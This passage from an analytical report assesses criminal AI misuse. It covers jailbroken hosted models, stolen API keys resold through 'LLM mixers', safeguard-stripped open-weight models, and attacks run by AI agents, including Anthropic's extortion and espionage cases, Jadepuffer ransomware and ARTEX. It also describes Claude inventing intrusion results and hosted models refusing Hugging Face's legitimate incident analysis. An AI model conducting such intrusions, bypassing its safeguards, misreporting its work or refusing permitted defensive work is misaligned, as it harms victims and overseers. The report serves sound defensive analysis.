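By contrast, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports that AI carried out or coordinated the work directly in most of the operations it describes. But Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they are not typical. Both findings can be true if criminals use AI mainly for emails and translation while a few capable groups let it run large parts of an attack. Rapid7's finding probably better describes the ordinary customer of a service like Kriminal, and Anthropic's the most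 serious users.

### Stolen access

Criminals can also bypass the storefronts and steal access to the models themselves. A company that builds AI into its products usually identifies itself to the supplier with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password and determines who is billed. Anyone who obtains the key can use the model at the company's expense. Security researchers call this theft LLMjacking, after large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

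The practice dates back to at least 2024, when Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* estimated that it could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. Some thieves wanted free use for themselves, while others sold access to people in sanctioned countries or people an AI company had banned. In the winter of 2025–26, Pillar Security's decoy AI systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes the campaign as a coordinated supply chain for finding, checking and selling access.

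The fullest account is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google and its incident-response business Mandiant published on 2 November 2026. Mandiant had dealt with several such thefts that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and the largest bills reached $1 million. In several cases the victim had not been using the supplier's AI services. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) explains that the intruders switched the services on with stolen keys.

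Google found that one group of criminals typically breaks in and another resells the access. Google calls the resellers' services "LLM Mixers" because they pool many stolen accounts and route customers' requests through them. The services' prices range from 10 cents to $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human*. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

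One mixer, Jet Night, sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. Help Net Security reports that a thief who supplied it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, leaving one organisation with a bill of nearly $1 million. That is almost $2 a request, far more than a short chat question would cost, so much of the use probably involved long documents or AI agents. The victims' losses are a poor measure of what the criminals earn, since Jet Night would have to sell about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in what that one victim was charged.

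Much smaller sums can do more harm to small firms. Three developers in Mexico who normally paid $180 a month received a bill for about $82,000 after two days of unauthorised use of their Gemini API key in February 2026. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that the developers feared insolvency and that Google pointed to customers' responsibility for protecting their keys.

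Thieves can obtain some keys without breaking in, because the keys are already public. Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys on public websites, where their owners had put them for harmless purposes such as displaying maps. The keys gained access to Google's Gemini models when someone switched Gemini on in the same project, according to The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026). Nobody has shown that thieves used those keys.

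Other sellers exploit free offers. Poison Claude, which Okta examined in July 2026, charges 5 to 15% of Anthropic's official prices. It says it does this by buying accounts that come with free introductory credit from cloud companies. An error by its operators let Okta see that it had 881 users, who are not necessarily criminals. Okta notes that much of the demand for cut-price access comes from China, where people often cannot buy American models directly, and many of them may only want help with programming.

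### What $50 a week buys

ThreatDown compares free models with one paid service, GhostGPT, a chatbot that costs $50 a week. GhostGPT also looks expensive compared with stolen access. At about $217 a month, it is more than three and a half times the price of Jet Night's unlimited plan, and within the range of $100 to $250 a month that Help Net Security gives for a comparable legitimate subscription.

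GhostGPT's customers are presumably paying for convenience and for answers without refusals, since a stolen Claude account comes with Claude's safeguards. But Rapid7 notes that there is little independent evidence of what GhostGPT can do, and some mixers also sell models with the safeguards bypassed. Okta warns that a middleman selling cheap access can read every request, sell the contents, or quietly substitute a weaker model for the one the customer paid for.

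### What the suppliers can do

ThreatDown argues that services like Kriminal are hard to shut down because each supplier sees only part of the operation. Cloudflare sees traffic and NowPayments sees a payment, but neither sees what the customer asked. The argument holds for those two companies but is much weaker for the model suppliers, which receive the requests. Kriminal also adds the same block of instructions to every request, which should make its traffic easier to recognise, at least until the operators change the wording. If xAI closed the accounts, Kriminal would lose its main model until it found a replacement.

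SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) points out that Grok's terms of use forbid both bypassing its safeguards and reselling its output. This gives a clear legal basis for acting against the accounts behind Kriminal, but no action had been publicly reported when the article came out on 19 August.

Suppliers can also make accounts harder to open. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie. This should deter casual abuse, though Rapid7 found sellers offering fake selfies, altered documents and manipulated video to get past other online services' identity checks. Monitoring can catch some of the accounts that get through. Criminals use programs to pool accounts, so that they can spread out their requests and continue when a supplier closes an account. Google Threat Intelligence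 Group recommends looking for network traces of these programs.

Stolen accounts weaken all of these measures. The real owner has already passed the identity check, and the thief's requests are mixed in with the owner's normal ones. Banning the account cuts off a paying customer, while the thief moves on to another key. Symantec found an attack tool that looks for other people's unprotected AI models and uses them to plan break-ins. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, this saves the operators money, keeps them anonymous and avoids bans.

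Revoking stolen keys hurts the resellers. Jet Night has announced several outages, which Google attributes to victims discovering the thefts. Help Net Security reports another case in which a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) made millions of requests with stolen credentials but lost access to those credentials after about a day.

Thieves who use a stolen key lightly may keep access for longer. Anthropic describes a criminal, probably linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A single intruder's use can go unnoticed in a large company's normal spending, while a sudden $100,000 bill attracts attention. Mixers that serve thousands of customers are therefore probably easier to detect than the attackers who do the most harm with each request.

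Two remedies would help against both. Mandiant advises companies to watch for changes to their AI accounts, especially services that someone has suddenly switched on. Okta, which sells login systems, wants suppliers to replace permanent keys with credentials that soon expire. A thief could still use a stolen credential but would have to keep stealing new ones, and a reseller could not promise customers a month of access with a key that expires the same day.

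## Downloadable models without safeguards

A criminal who runs an AI model on their own computer doesn't need an account with its developer. Meta, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba publish open-weight models, usually after training them to refuse harmful requests. People who have a model's weights can remove most of those refusals, and many share the altered models on Hugging Face. ThreatDown counted 6,644 of these safeguard-free models, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days, and lists this finding first in its executive summary.

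The count covers models with any of five labels, such as "uncensored". The chapter about them is titled "Millions of malicious models", but the millions are downloads, and ThreatDown did not establish that any of the models was malicious.

### The growth in new models

ThreatDown also counted the models by the month in which they first appeared:

| Quarter | New models each month | Total |
|---|---|---|
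| July to September 2025 | 75, 132, 81 | 288 |
| October to December 2025 | 89, 254, 329 | 672 |
| January to March 2026 | 316, 361, 691 | 1,368 |
| April to June 2026 | 822, 561, 611 | 1,994 |

ThreatDown correctly writes that the number of new models roughly tripled, from 672 in the last quarter of 2025 to 1,994 in the second quarter of 2026. But the growth came mostly in two jumps, in November and March, and the monthly figure fell by about a third after its peak in April. The figures for earlier months may also be too low, because a count made in July 2026 would miss any models that were no longer on the site.

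*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, traces the November jump to a program, released in autumn 2025, that automated the work of altering models. It attributes more than half of the new altered models in November 2025 to this program. Publishers produced about 89 altered models a month before the release and about 338 a month afterwards. The program's name is one of the five labels ThreatDown searched for. Much of the increase therefore reflects that altering a model became easier, and is little evidence that more criminals wanted one. The study covers January 2024 to early March 2026, so it can't explain the second jump.

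### Originals and copies

Many of the models without safeguards on Hugging Face are compressed copies of others. After someone publishes an altered model, other people compress it by storing its parameters less precisely, so that it fits on an ordinary computer. 10a Labs found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 for each original. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models without safeguards, about three-quarters of them compressed.

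ThreatDown calls the 6,644 models it counted distinct, and it may have excluded most copies. It counted 254 for November 2025, close to the roughly 240 originals in 10a Labs' data for that month. It counted 316 for January 2026 and 361 for February, while 10a Labs counted roughly 900 to 1,100 uploads of all kinds in the busiest months of early 2026. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 8,000 search results on Hugging Face for just one of the labels. If ThreatDown did exclude copies, its count of models is conservative, but it does not explain how it treated them or whether the 22 million downloads include downloads of copies.

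### What counts as a download

The 22 million downloads average about 3,300 per model, but they do not represent 22 million people. An October 2024 version of Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for certain files. For many models, this is a small file that holds the model's settings. A program that checks the file's details without downloading it also adds one to the total. For a common compressed format, every model file counts, so a person who downloads a collection of ten versions registers ten downloads, though Hugging Face says most people take only one.

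Hugging Face counts downloads more strictly for datasets, the collections of text or images that developers use to train models. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all the files that one internet address fetches within five minutes count as a single download. Hugging Face describes no such rule for models.

Automated systems can add many downloads to the count. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, points out that software running on a newly rented cloud machine has to download its model again. A developer whose system started 100 new machines a day could generate 3,000 downloads a month, almost as many as the average model in ThreatDown's count. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the total comes from repeat or automated requests. SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* was more careful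 than most coverage of the report, noting that the figures don't show how many people downloaded the models.

The count also misses some use, because Hugging Face wouldn't record it if someone passed on a downloaded model or offered it to thousands of others through a website. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had spread to other platforms.

Downloads are also concentrated in a few accounts and models. In Sokhansanj's data on 8,608 listings from 1,303 accounts, 20 accounts received 85.8% of the downloads. If the same were true of ThreatDown's models, 20 accounts would have received about 19 million of the 22 million downloads. Lin and colleagues found an average of about 15,500 downloads per model since publication, but only 8% of the models had passed 10,000. The most downloaded, with nearly 20 million, was an ordinary early model from Mistral. They included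 it because it came without safeguards, although nobody had modified it to remove them.

The 8,608 listings Sokhansanj counted had about 43 million recorded downloads by September 2025, only slightly more than a single popular Alibaba model. ThreatDown's figure for one month is half that running total, which suggests that downloads have grown quickly. However, the two searches used different labels, and automated requests may account for some of the difference.

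### What the label proves

A publisher can call a model "uncensored" without testing it. ThreatDown's press release accurately describes the models as "advertised as guardrail-free", but a caption in the report omits the word "advertised". Two academic studies have checked how such models behave.

Lin and colleagues gave 84 of their models five harmful requests in each of 11 categories. The models answered 69% of the requests on average, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. The rate was highest for malware, at 89%, and lowest for adult content, at 40%. These figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers counted any response without a typical refusal phrase as an answer, even if it was evasive.

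Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 requests. Counting partial answers, the altered models complied with 80% of requests on average and the unaltered models with 19%. The altered models were three to four times as likely to answer a harmful request, but they still refused between a fifth and a third of the requests, and results varied widely from one model to another.

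Neither study tested whether the models were good at hacking. Lin and colleagues had other AI models rate how harmful the answers were, but a program that looks harmful may not run. Removing refusals also doesn't teach a model anything new. Sokhansanj cites research in which altered models performed about as well on general tasks as the originals, so a model that could not find a flaw in a web browser before the change would probably be no better at it afterwards.

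Most of these models are also small. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data is about 8 billion parameters, and a model of that size fits on the graphics card of a good gaming computer. It can draft a deceptive email or a simple script, but it is far less capable than a frontier model. The largest open-weight models come much closer to the frontier in hacking, but they need more powerful and expensive machines. Because the total of 6,644 gives every model equal weight, it does not show how many would be useful in a serious attack.

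### Who uses them

Lin and colleagues also looked at what publishers said their models were for. Many descriptions mentioned several purposes:

| Purpose in the publisher's description | Models |
|---|---|
| General content without restrictions | 5,056 |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 |
| Programming without restrictions | 807 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |

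Publishers described only about 4% of the 11,598 models as suitable for offensive cybersecurity, which includes lawful work by people hired to test companies' defences. The medical models suggest another ordinary motive, since a cautious model may refuse a reasonable question about drugs or the body. But publishers' descriptions don't show what people do with a model after downloading it, and a general-purpose model could also help a criminal.

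Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 websites ran on these models. Of those, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some of the role-play was seriously harmful, including sexual content involving children.

10a Labs examined 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs 16%. 10a Labs classed 25% of the programs as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve lawful or harmful purposes. It used an AI model to classify the programs and did not check the results against human judgement, so the 25% is a rough estimate.

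Lawful businesses and criminals sometimes use the same models. 10a Labs describes how Venice, a commercial AI service, commissioned a model without safeguards, which other people then compressed and republished 73 times. At least one of the 77 GitHub projects that used Venice's service or this model was an imitation of WormGPT.

Direct evidence of criminal interest is limited. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about safeguard-free models on three underground forums, where experienced users helped newcomers build free alternatives to paid services such as WormGPT. Cisco Talos also reports that some cybercriminals use such models. But Trend Micro found that criminals still rely on commercial models whose safeguards they have bypassed. This makes sense because commercial models are usually more capable and need no special hardware. ThreatDown expects criminals to choose free models over paid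 services, but that depends on whether the free models are capable enough for the task.

The growing number of models is also a poor guide to how much people use them. 10a Labs found that the number of new programs on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began to speed up in mid-2025, months before the surge in new models, and 10a Labs attributes it to software that made the models easier to install.

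### Use without a provider

ThreatDown's strongest argument about these models is that no provider can see the requests or cut off the user, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the attacker in Mexico. This argument does not depend on the download figures. The November update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise warned that people can use and modify open-weight models without the developer's oversight.

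This also makes criminal use hard to measure. AI companies report the misuse they find on their own services, so their reports would contain little about local models even if criminals used them every day. The small number of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

ThreatDown goes too far, though, in writing that local models leave "nothing to monitor, log, intercept, or restrict". An attacker still has to enter the victim's network, where failed logins and unusual commands can reveal the intrusion. Someone as careless as the attacker in Mexico could also leave behind records of conversations with a local model.

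Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the spread of open-weight models as irreversible. Hugging Face can delete a listing, but 10a Labs argues that this does little to reduce supply, because copies remain under other accounts and in other libraries. However, three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from the site. Action against the busiest accounts could slow the supply of new copies, though it would not affect those already on people's computers.

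Developers could also try to make their models safer before release by filtering harmful topics out of the training data. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites evidence that this prevents misuse more reliably. A model that never learned something cannot reveal it when someone removes its refusals. But the update calls the available methods immature. Filtering is also likely to be harder for hacking than for some other dangers, since much of what attackers need to know about software is also useful to programmers.

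### The defenders' case for open weights

Open-weight models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found in July 2026 after an AI agent broke into part of its systems. The company wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The work involved submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News later named Claude Opus and Claude Fable among the models that had refused.

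Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own systems before an attack.

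The case is good evidence for open weights but gives little support for removing safeguards. The model Hugging Face names is Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2, not an altered copy, and the company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers could deal with the refusals by giving verified investigators special access, although sensitive data would still have to leave the victim's systems. The attacker was an agent OpenAI was testing internally, not a criminal with a downloaded model, according to a later Hugging Face finding quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

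Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, technology companies made a broader case for open-weight models in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories on the first day, including Nvidia and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories soon afterwards, and by 3 August there were more than 270.

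The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from relying on a single supplier. They say defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix more weaknesses in a model they can examine. They concede that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Hugging Face and Venice signed.

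Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, but he doubted that openness would favour defenders. His main example was biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence took years to develop. He wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

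Software favours attackers less than biology does, because a maker can often fix a flaw within days, although the patch gap still gives attackers time to exploit it. Testing before release would also have to allow for later changes, since a model's behaviour at release is a poor guide to how modified versions will behave. The Singapore Consensus recommends studying what an open-weight model could do after someone has deliberately altered it for harmful use.

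The dispute took place amid reports that some US officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would do little about the models ThreatDown counted, because criminals could still download them. It also would not cover most altered models, since 10a Labs traced 57% to Western originals and 38% to Chinese ones. The ban could, however, have kept Hugging Face, an American company, from using GLM-5.2.

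## Attacks run by AI agents and malware that queries a model

Attackers can use a model in two ways during a break-in. An AI agent can conduct the attack from the attacker's side, scanning the victim's systems, reading the results and choosing what to try next, as Claude did for much of the Mexican campaign. Malware already running on the victim's computer can also query a model for commands and carry them out. ThreatDown's report covers both on a single page.

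The report's examples of agents are two unrelated operations that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. A criminal seeking ransom money ran one, an extortion campaign, and a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state ran the other, to spy. ThreatDown conflates them by describing the extortion campaign and then adding that "it was later revealed" that a state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets.

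### The extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

Claude scanned thousands of the gateways that employees use to log in from home, looking for weak ones. Inside the victims' networks, it collected passwords, copied files and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then studied the victims' finances to work out how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes that quoted their financial figures. The ransoms ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, usually due within two or three days. The attacker encrypted nothing, so victims would have been paying only to keep the stolen data private.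 Anthropic gives no figure for payments.

The attacker overcame Claude's safeguards and gave it a standing file of instructions with preferred methods and a checklist for each new network. Anthropic says Claude nevertheless made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. Anthropic does not estimate Claude's share of the work. The only errors it mentions are some early disguises that failed to evade antivirus software, which Claude then replaced.

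Anthropic has given two accounts of how autonomously Claude acted. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that people had been "very much in the loop directing operations". ThreatDown follows the stronger account in its introduction, which says that AI can run extortion campaigns autonomously. The later account fits the instruction file better. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic published simulations of the instructions and ransom notes, not the originals.

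### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the spying operation in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) counts roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful break-ins. Some coverage counted every target as a breach, including CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, which opens by reporting that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

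The attackers built a program that divided each intrusion into small jobs and handed them to several copies of Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source software. The operators had overcome Claude's safeguards beforehand.

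Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests and the pattern of activity. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as moving from looking for flaws to exploiting them, using stolen passwords and choosing which data to take. In its shorter summary, Anthropic writes that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

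The 80 to 90% figure does not seem to include the preparation. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the program and that this was the hardest part. He also estimated that the same operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. One operator doing the work of ten would fit the percentage, although both estimates come from Anthropic. By his account, skilled people prepared the attack and then needed far fewer people to carry it out.

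Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to spend time checking its claims, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's own summary at first wrongly said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. That rate is much lower, but still faster than a person could work.

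### The dispute over Anthropic's evidence

Security researchers objected mainly that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and the digital fingerprints of files. A company that exposes a hacking group normally publishes these so that others can search their own systems for them. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained on LinkedIn that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products already detected the techniques it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it.

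Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable the output had been. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier about another group, believed to be linked to China. Volexity also concluded that the group had used language models, but its report included technical traces that others could check.

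Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released open models, went further and accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. His accusation is about Anthropic's motive and has no bearing on whether the intrusions took place.

The attribution to China also drew doubts. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would use a closely watched American service when it could run a model privately, and suspected that the hackers wanted to be noticed. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, and a choice of targets that suited China's security ministry. The operators also kept office hours and took weekends off. Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence.

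No critic showed that the campaign did not happen. Their best point is that only Anthropic held the logs, so readers have to take the 80 to 90% figure on trust. The Mexican case, in which outside companies recovered the attacker's files, has since made it much easier to believe that Claude could do this kind of work, but it does not confirm the percentage.

### Jadepuffer

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), published on 1 July by the cloud security company Sysdig, describes what the company considers the first documented ransomware attack that a language model drove from beginning to end. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attacker demands payment for the key. Sysdig named the operator behind the attack Jadepuffer and published detailed technical evidence.

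The agent entered through a publicly known flaw in Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications. It searched the server for passwords and keys and tried default logins on neighbouring services. It then attacked a separate server that held a company's database and the settings for its other software. It encrypted all 1,342 of those settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It went on to delete entire databases, which it described in a code comment as the most valuable ones.

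Sysdig cites such comments as evidence that a model was at work, since people seldom write them in commands they will use only once. The agent's response to failure is stronger evidence. When an account it had created could not log in, the agent took 31 seconds to send a 15-line correction that addressed the actual fault, and the next login succeeded. It sent more than 600 distinct pieces of code during the operation. It also read and acted on text that someone had planted on the server, which a fixed script could not have understood.

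That planted text and Clark's remark that one stolen file stayed "inside the jail" suggest that the Langflow server was a decoy for attackers. If so, Sysdig could see the agent's commands very clearly but had less direct evidence of their effect on the database server. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had already copied the databases elsewhere before deleting them, but Sysdig found no sign that it had.

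How much the operator contributed is less clear. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions and does not know where the agent got the administrator password for the database. A person may have supplied both the password and the target. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who objected that journalists were using the name Jadepuffer for the AI and forgetting the person who directed it.

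Walton also thought the operator looked like an amateur. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so a victim who paid could not have recovered the data. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a well-known example from Bitcoin's technical documentation, and Walton inferred that the operator had not provided one. Clark leaves open whether the model recalled the address from its training data or the operator controlled it, because the address also belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins.

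*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reported on 20 July that Jadepuffer had returned to the same Langflow server with a purpose-built program, ENCFORGE, and the same contact address. ENCFORGE looks for about 180 types of file, including those used to store AI models and training data. It also locks its encryption key so that only the holder of a second, private key can recover it, which corrects the mistake that had made the first ransom demand worthless. When an attempt to download ENCFORGE to the server failed, the agent wrote and revised a series of scripts in less than six minutes to get it there by another route.

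"Fully autonomous" therefore fairly describes how the agent carried out the first attack, but not the whole crime. The agent could diagnose a failed login in half a minute, but it did not account for an extortionist's need to keep the key, and apparently nobody had included that in its instructions.

### ARTEX and other open-source agents

Jadepuffer's operator and the spies of 2025 each had their own set-up, but from August 2026 attackers could use a ready-made one called ARTEX. It is an open-source agent for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. The user states a goal in plain language, and a team of agents turns it into commands. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, warns that various attackers have used ARTEX against organisations around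 the world, in some cases going from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

ARTEX has no built-in model, so users connect it to one of their choice, such as Claude, GPT, Grok or DeepSeek. DeepSeek's Flash family was the most common choice on the attackers' installations that researchers examined. The FBI says it is capable, fairly cheap and has no visible safeguards against this kind of work. ThreatDown's report concentrates on disguised frontier models and altered downloadable models, but many ARTEX users needed neither because a cheap mainstream model did what they asked.

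iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists four known campaigns:

| Attackers | Targets | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a China-aligned group | More than 2,250 Microsoft 365 customers, reached through the software company ConnectWise | At least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |
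| A Chinese-speaking attacker who also used Claude Code | Three large South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| A South Korean gang, seven of whose suspected members police arrested | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, mostly with ARTEX |

The FBI writes that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes attempted sign-ins to that number. The second description is probably more accurate, since only 162 victims are confirmed. If so, about 7% of the attempts succeeded. For Vapor Panda, the success rate is below 5%. The true rates may be higher, because some victims may not have noticed. But a low success rate need not discourage an attacker whose software makes the attempts, and 162 compromised organisations is a large number for one campaign.

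The campaigns also weaken Saade's doubt about the 2025 espionage case. At least two Chinese groups used a public hacking tool a year later, which makes it less surprising that an earlier group would have used a public model.

ARTEX mostly exploits familiar weaknesses, such as poor administrator passwords, web services that require no login and keys left in a website's code. The FBI says it is especially good at finding these weaknesses in neglected systems, like supplier portals and old staff applications. It sends large numbers of requests that can set off alarms, and in at least one case security software blocked its attempts to reach the servers that control a company's user accounts. But defenders have little time to react to the alarms, and ARTEX's agents have also listed computers that lacked a particular security product.

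*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) names the developer of ARTEX as the Chinese engineer Li Puhua. The developer said the tool was for authorised testing and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. He withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies and a paid version remain available. By early November, researchers at the security company Censys had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, and the count would not include panels on private networks.

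According to Greig, Amazon's researchers found that separate groups linked to China were using ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models on a large scale, then using those keys to run the AI that searched for more.

ARTEX is one of several such tools, some of them older. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* reports that criminals used HexStrike AI, which lets a model operate more than 150 security tools, against recently disclosed flaws about two weeks after its sixth version was released. Unit 42 describes an attacker who ran DeepSeek through Hermes Agent, a general-purpose open-source agent, and controlled it through the messaging service Telegram. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that Google has also seen attackers use CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI, and at least one operator run an agent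 that turns new patches into exploits. Google's analysts say that for now these tools "trade stealth for velocity", and expect them to become harder to detect and less dependent on people.

### LAMEHUG and its relatives

Malware that queries a model is much less well documented. The main case is LAMEHUG, which CERT-UA, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, disclosed in July 2025. Ukrainian officials received it in emails that appeared to come from a ministry. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group.

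LAMEHUG contained prewritten prompts for Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. It sent them to the model through Hugging Face's online service to get Windows commands that would collect details about the computer and copy documents from commonly used folders. LAMEHUG then ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers.

Google, which calls the same program PROMPTSTEAL, reported in November 2025 that this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. ThreatDown takes its account from that publication. Google also described several related programs, and they differ greatly in how far they had got:

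| Program | Status in late 2025 | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG (PROMPTSTEAL) | Used by state hackers against Ukraine | Hugging Face's service |
| PROMPTFLUX, which asks a model to rewrite its code | Still in development, with no known victims | Google's Gemini service |
| QUIETVAULT, which steals developers' passwords and keys | Used in real attacks | AI tools already installed on the victim's computer |
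| PromptLock, a ransomware program | Academic prototype | An open-weight model on a computer the operator chooses |

ThreatDown refers to "several malware families" without separating prototypes from malware used in attacks. The distinction matters because a prototype can be mistaken for a real threat, as PromptLock was. Researchers at the security company ESET found it in August 2025 and announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware, before a team at New York University explained that it was their experiment. CyberScoop mentions the same team's work as a research forerunner of the espionage campaign.

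The model added little to LAMEHUG, which needed much the same commands on every computer. A competent programmer could have written them into the program in an afternoon. LAMEHUG's operators may have wanted to test how well the method worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* reports that two engineers at MITRE, an American research organisation, similarly considered LAMEHUG a trial run for later attacks.

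### What security software can still detect

Traditional antivirus software compares files with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, such as a file's digital fingerprint or a distinctive stretch of code. The model produced LAMEHUG's harmful commands while the program was running, so they were not in the file. The model could also word them differently each time. ThreatDown says this leaves signature scanning "with nothing to match".

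That is true of the commands, but the program that requests them is still a file. It has to contain its questions, or a way to fetch them, and the address of the model's provider, and it usually contains a key to the provider's service. Once researchers have found one copy, they can write signatures for these parts and search for other programs that combine an AI key with suspicious questions. The provider can also revoke the key, which stops the malware from getting commands until its operators supply a new key.

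Signatures also miss new malware that doesn't query a model while it runs. ENCFORGE is an ordinary compiled program, and none of the common threat databases recognised it when Sysdig analysed it. The weakness ThreatDown describes is therefore old, and models make it worse mainly by making new or altered programs easier to produce.

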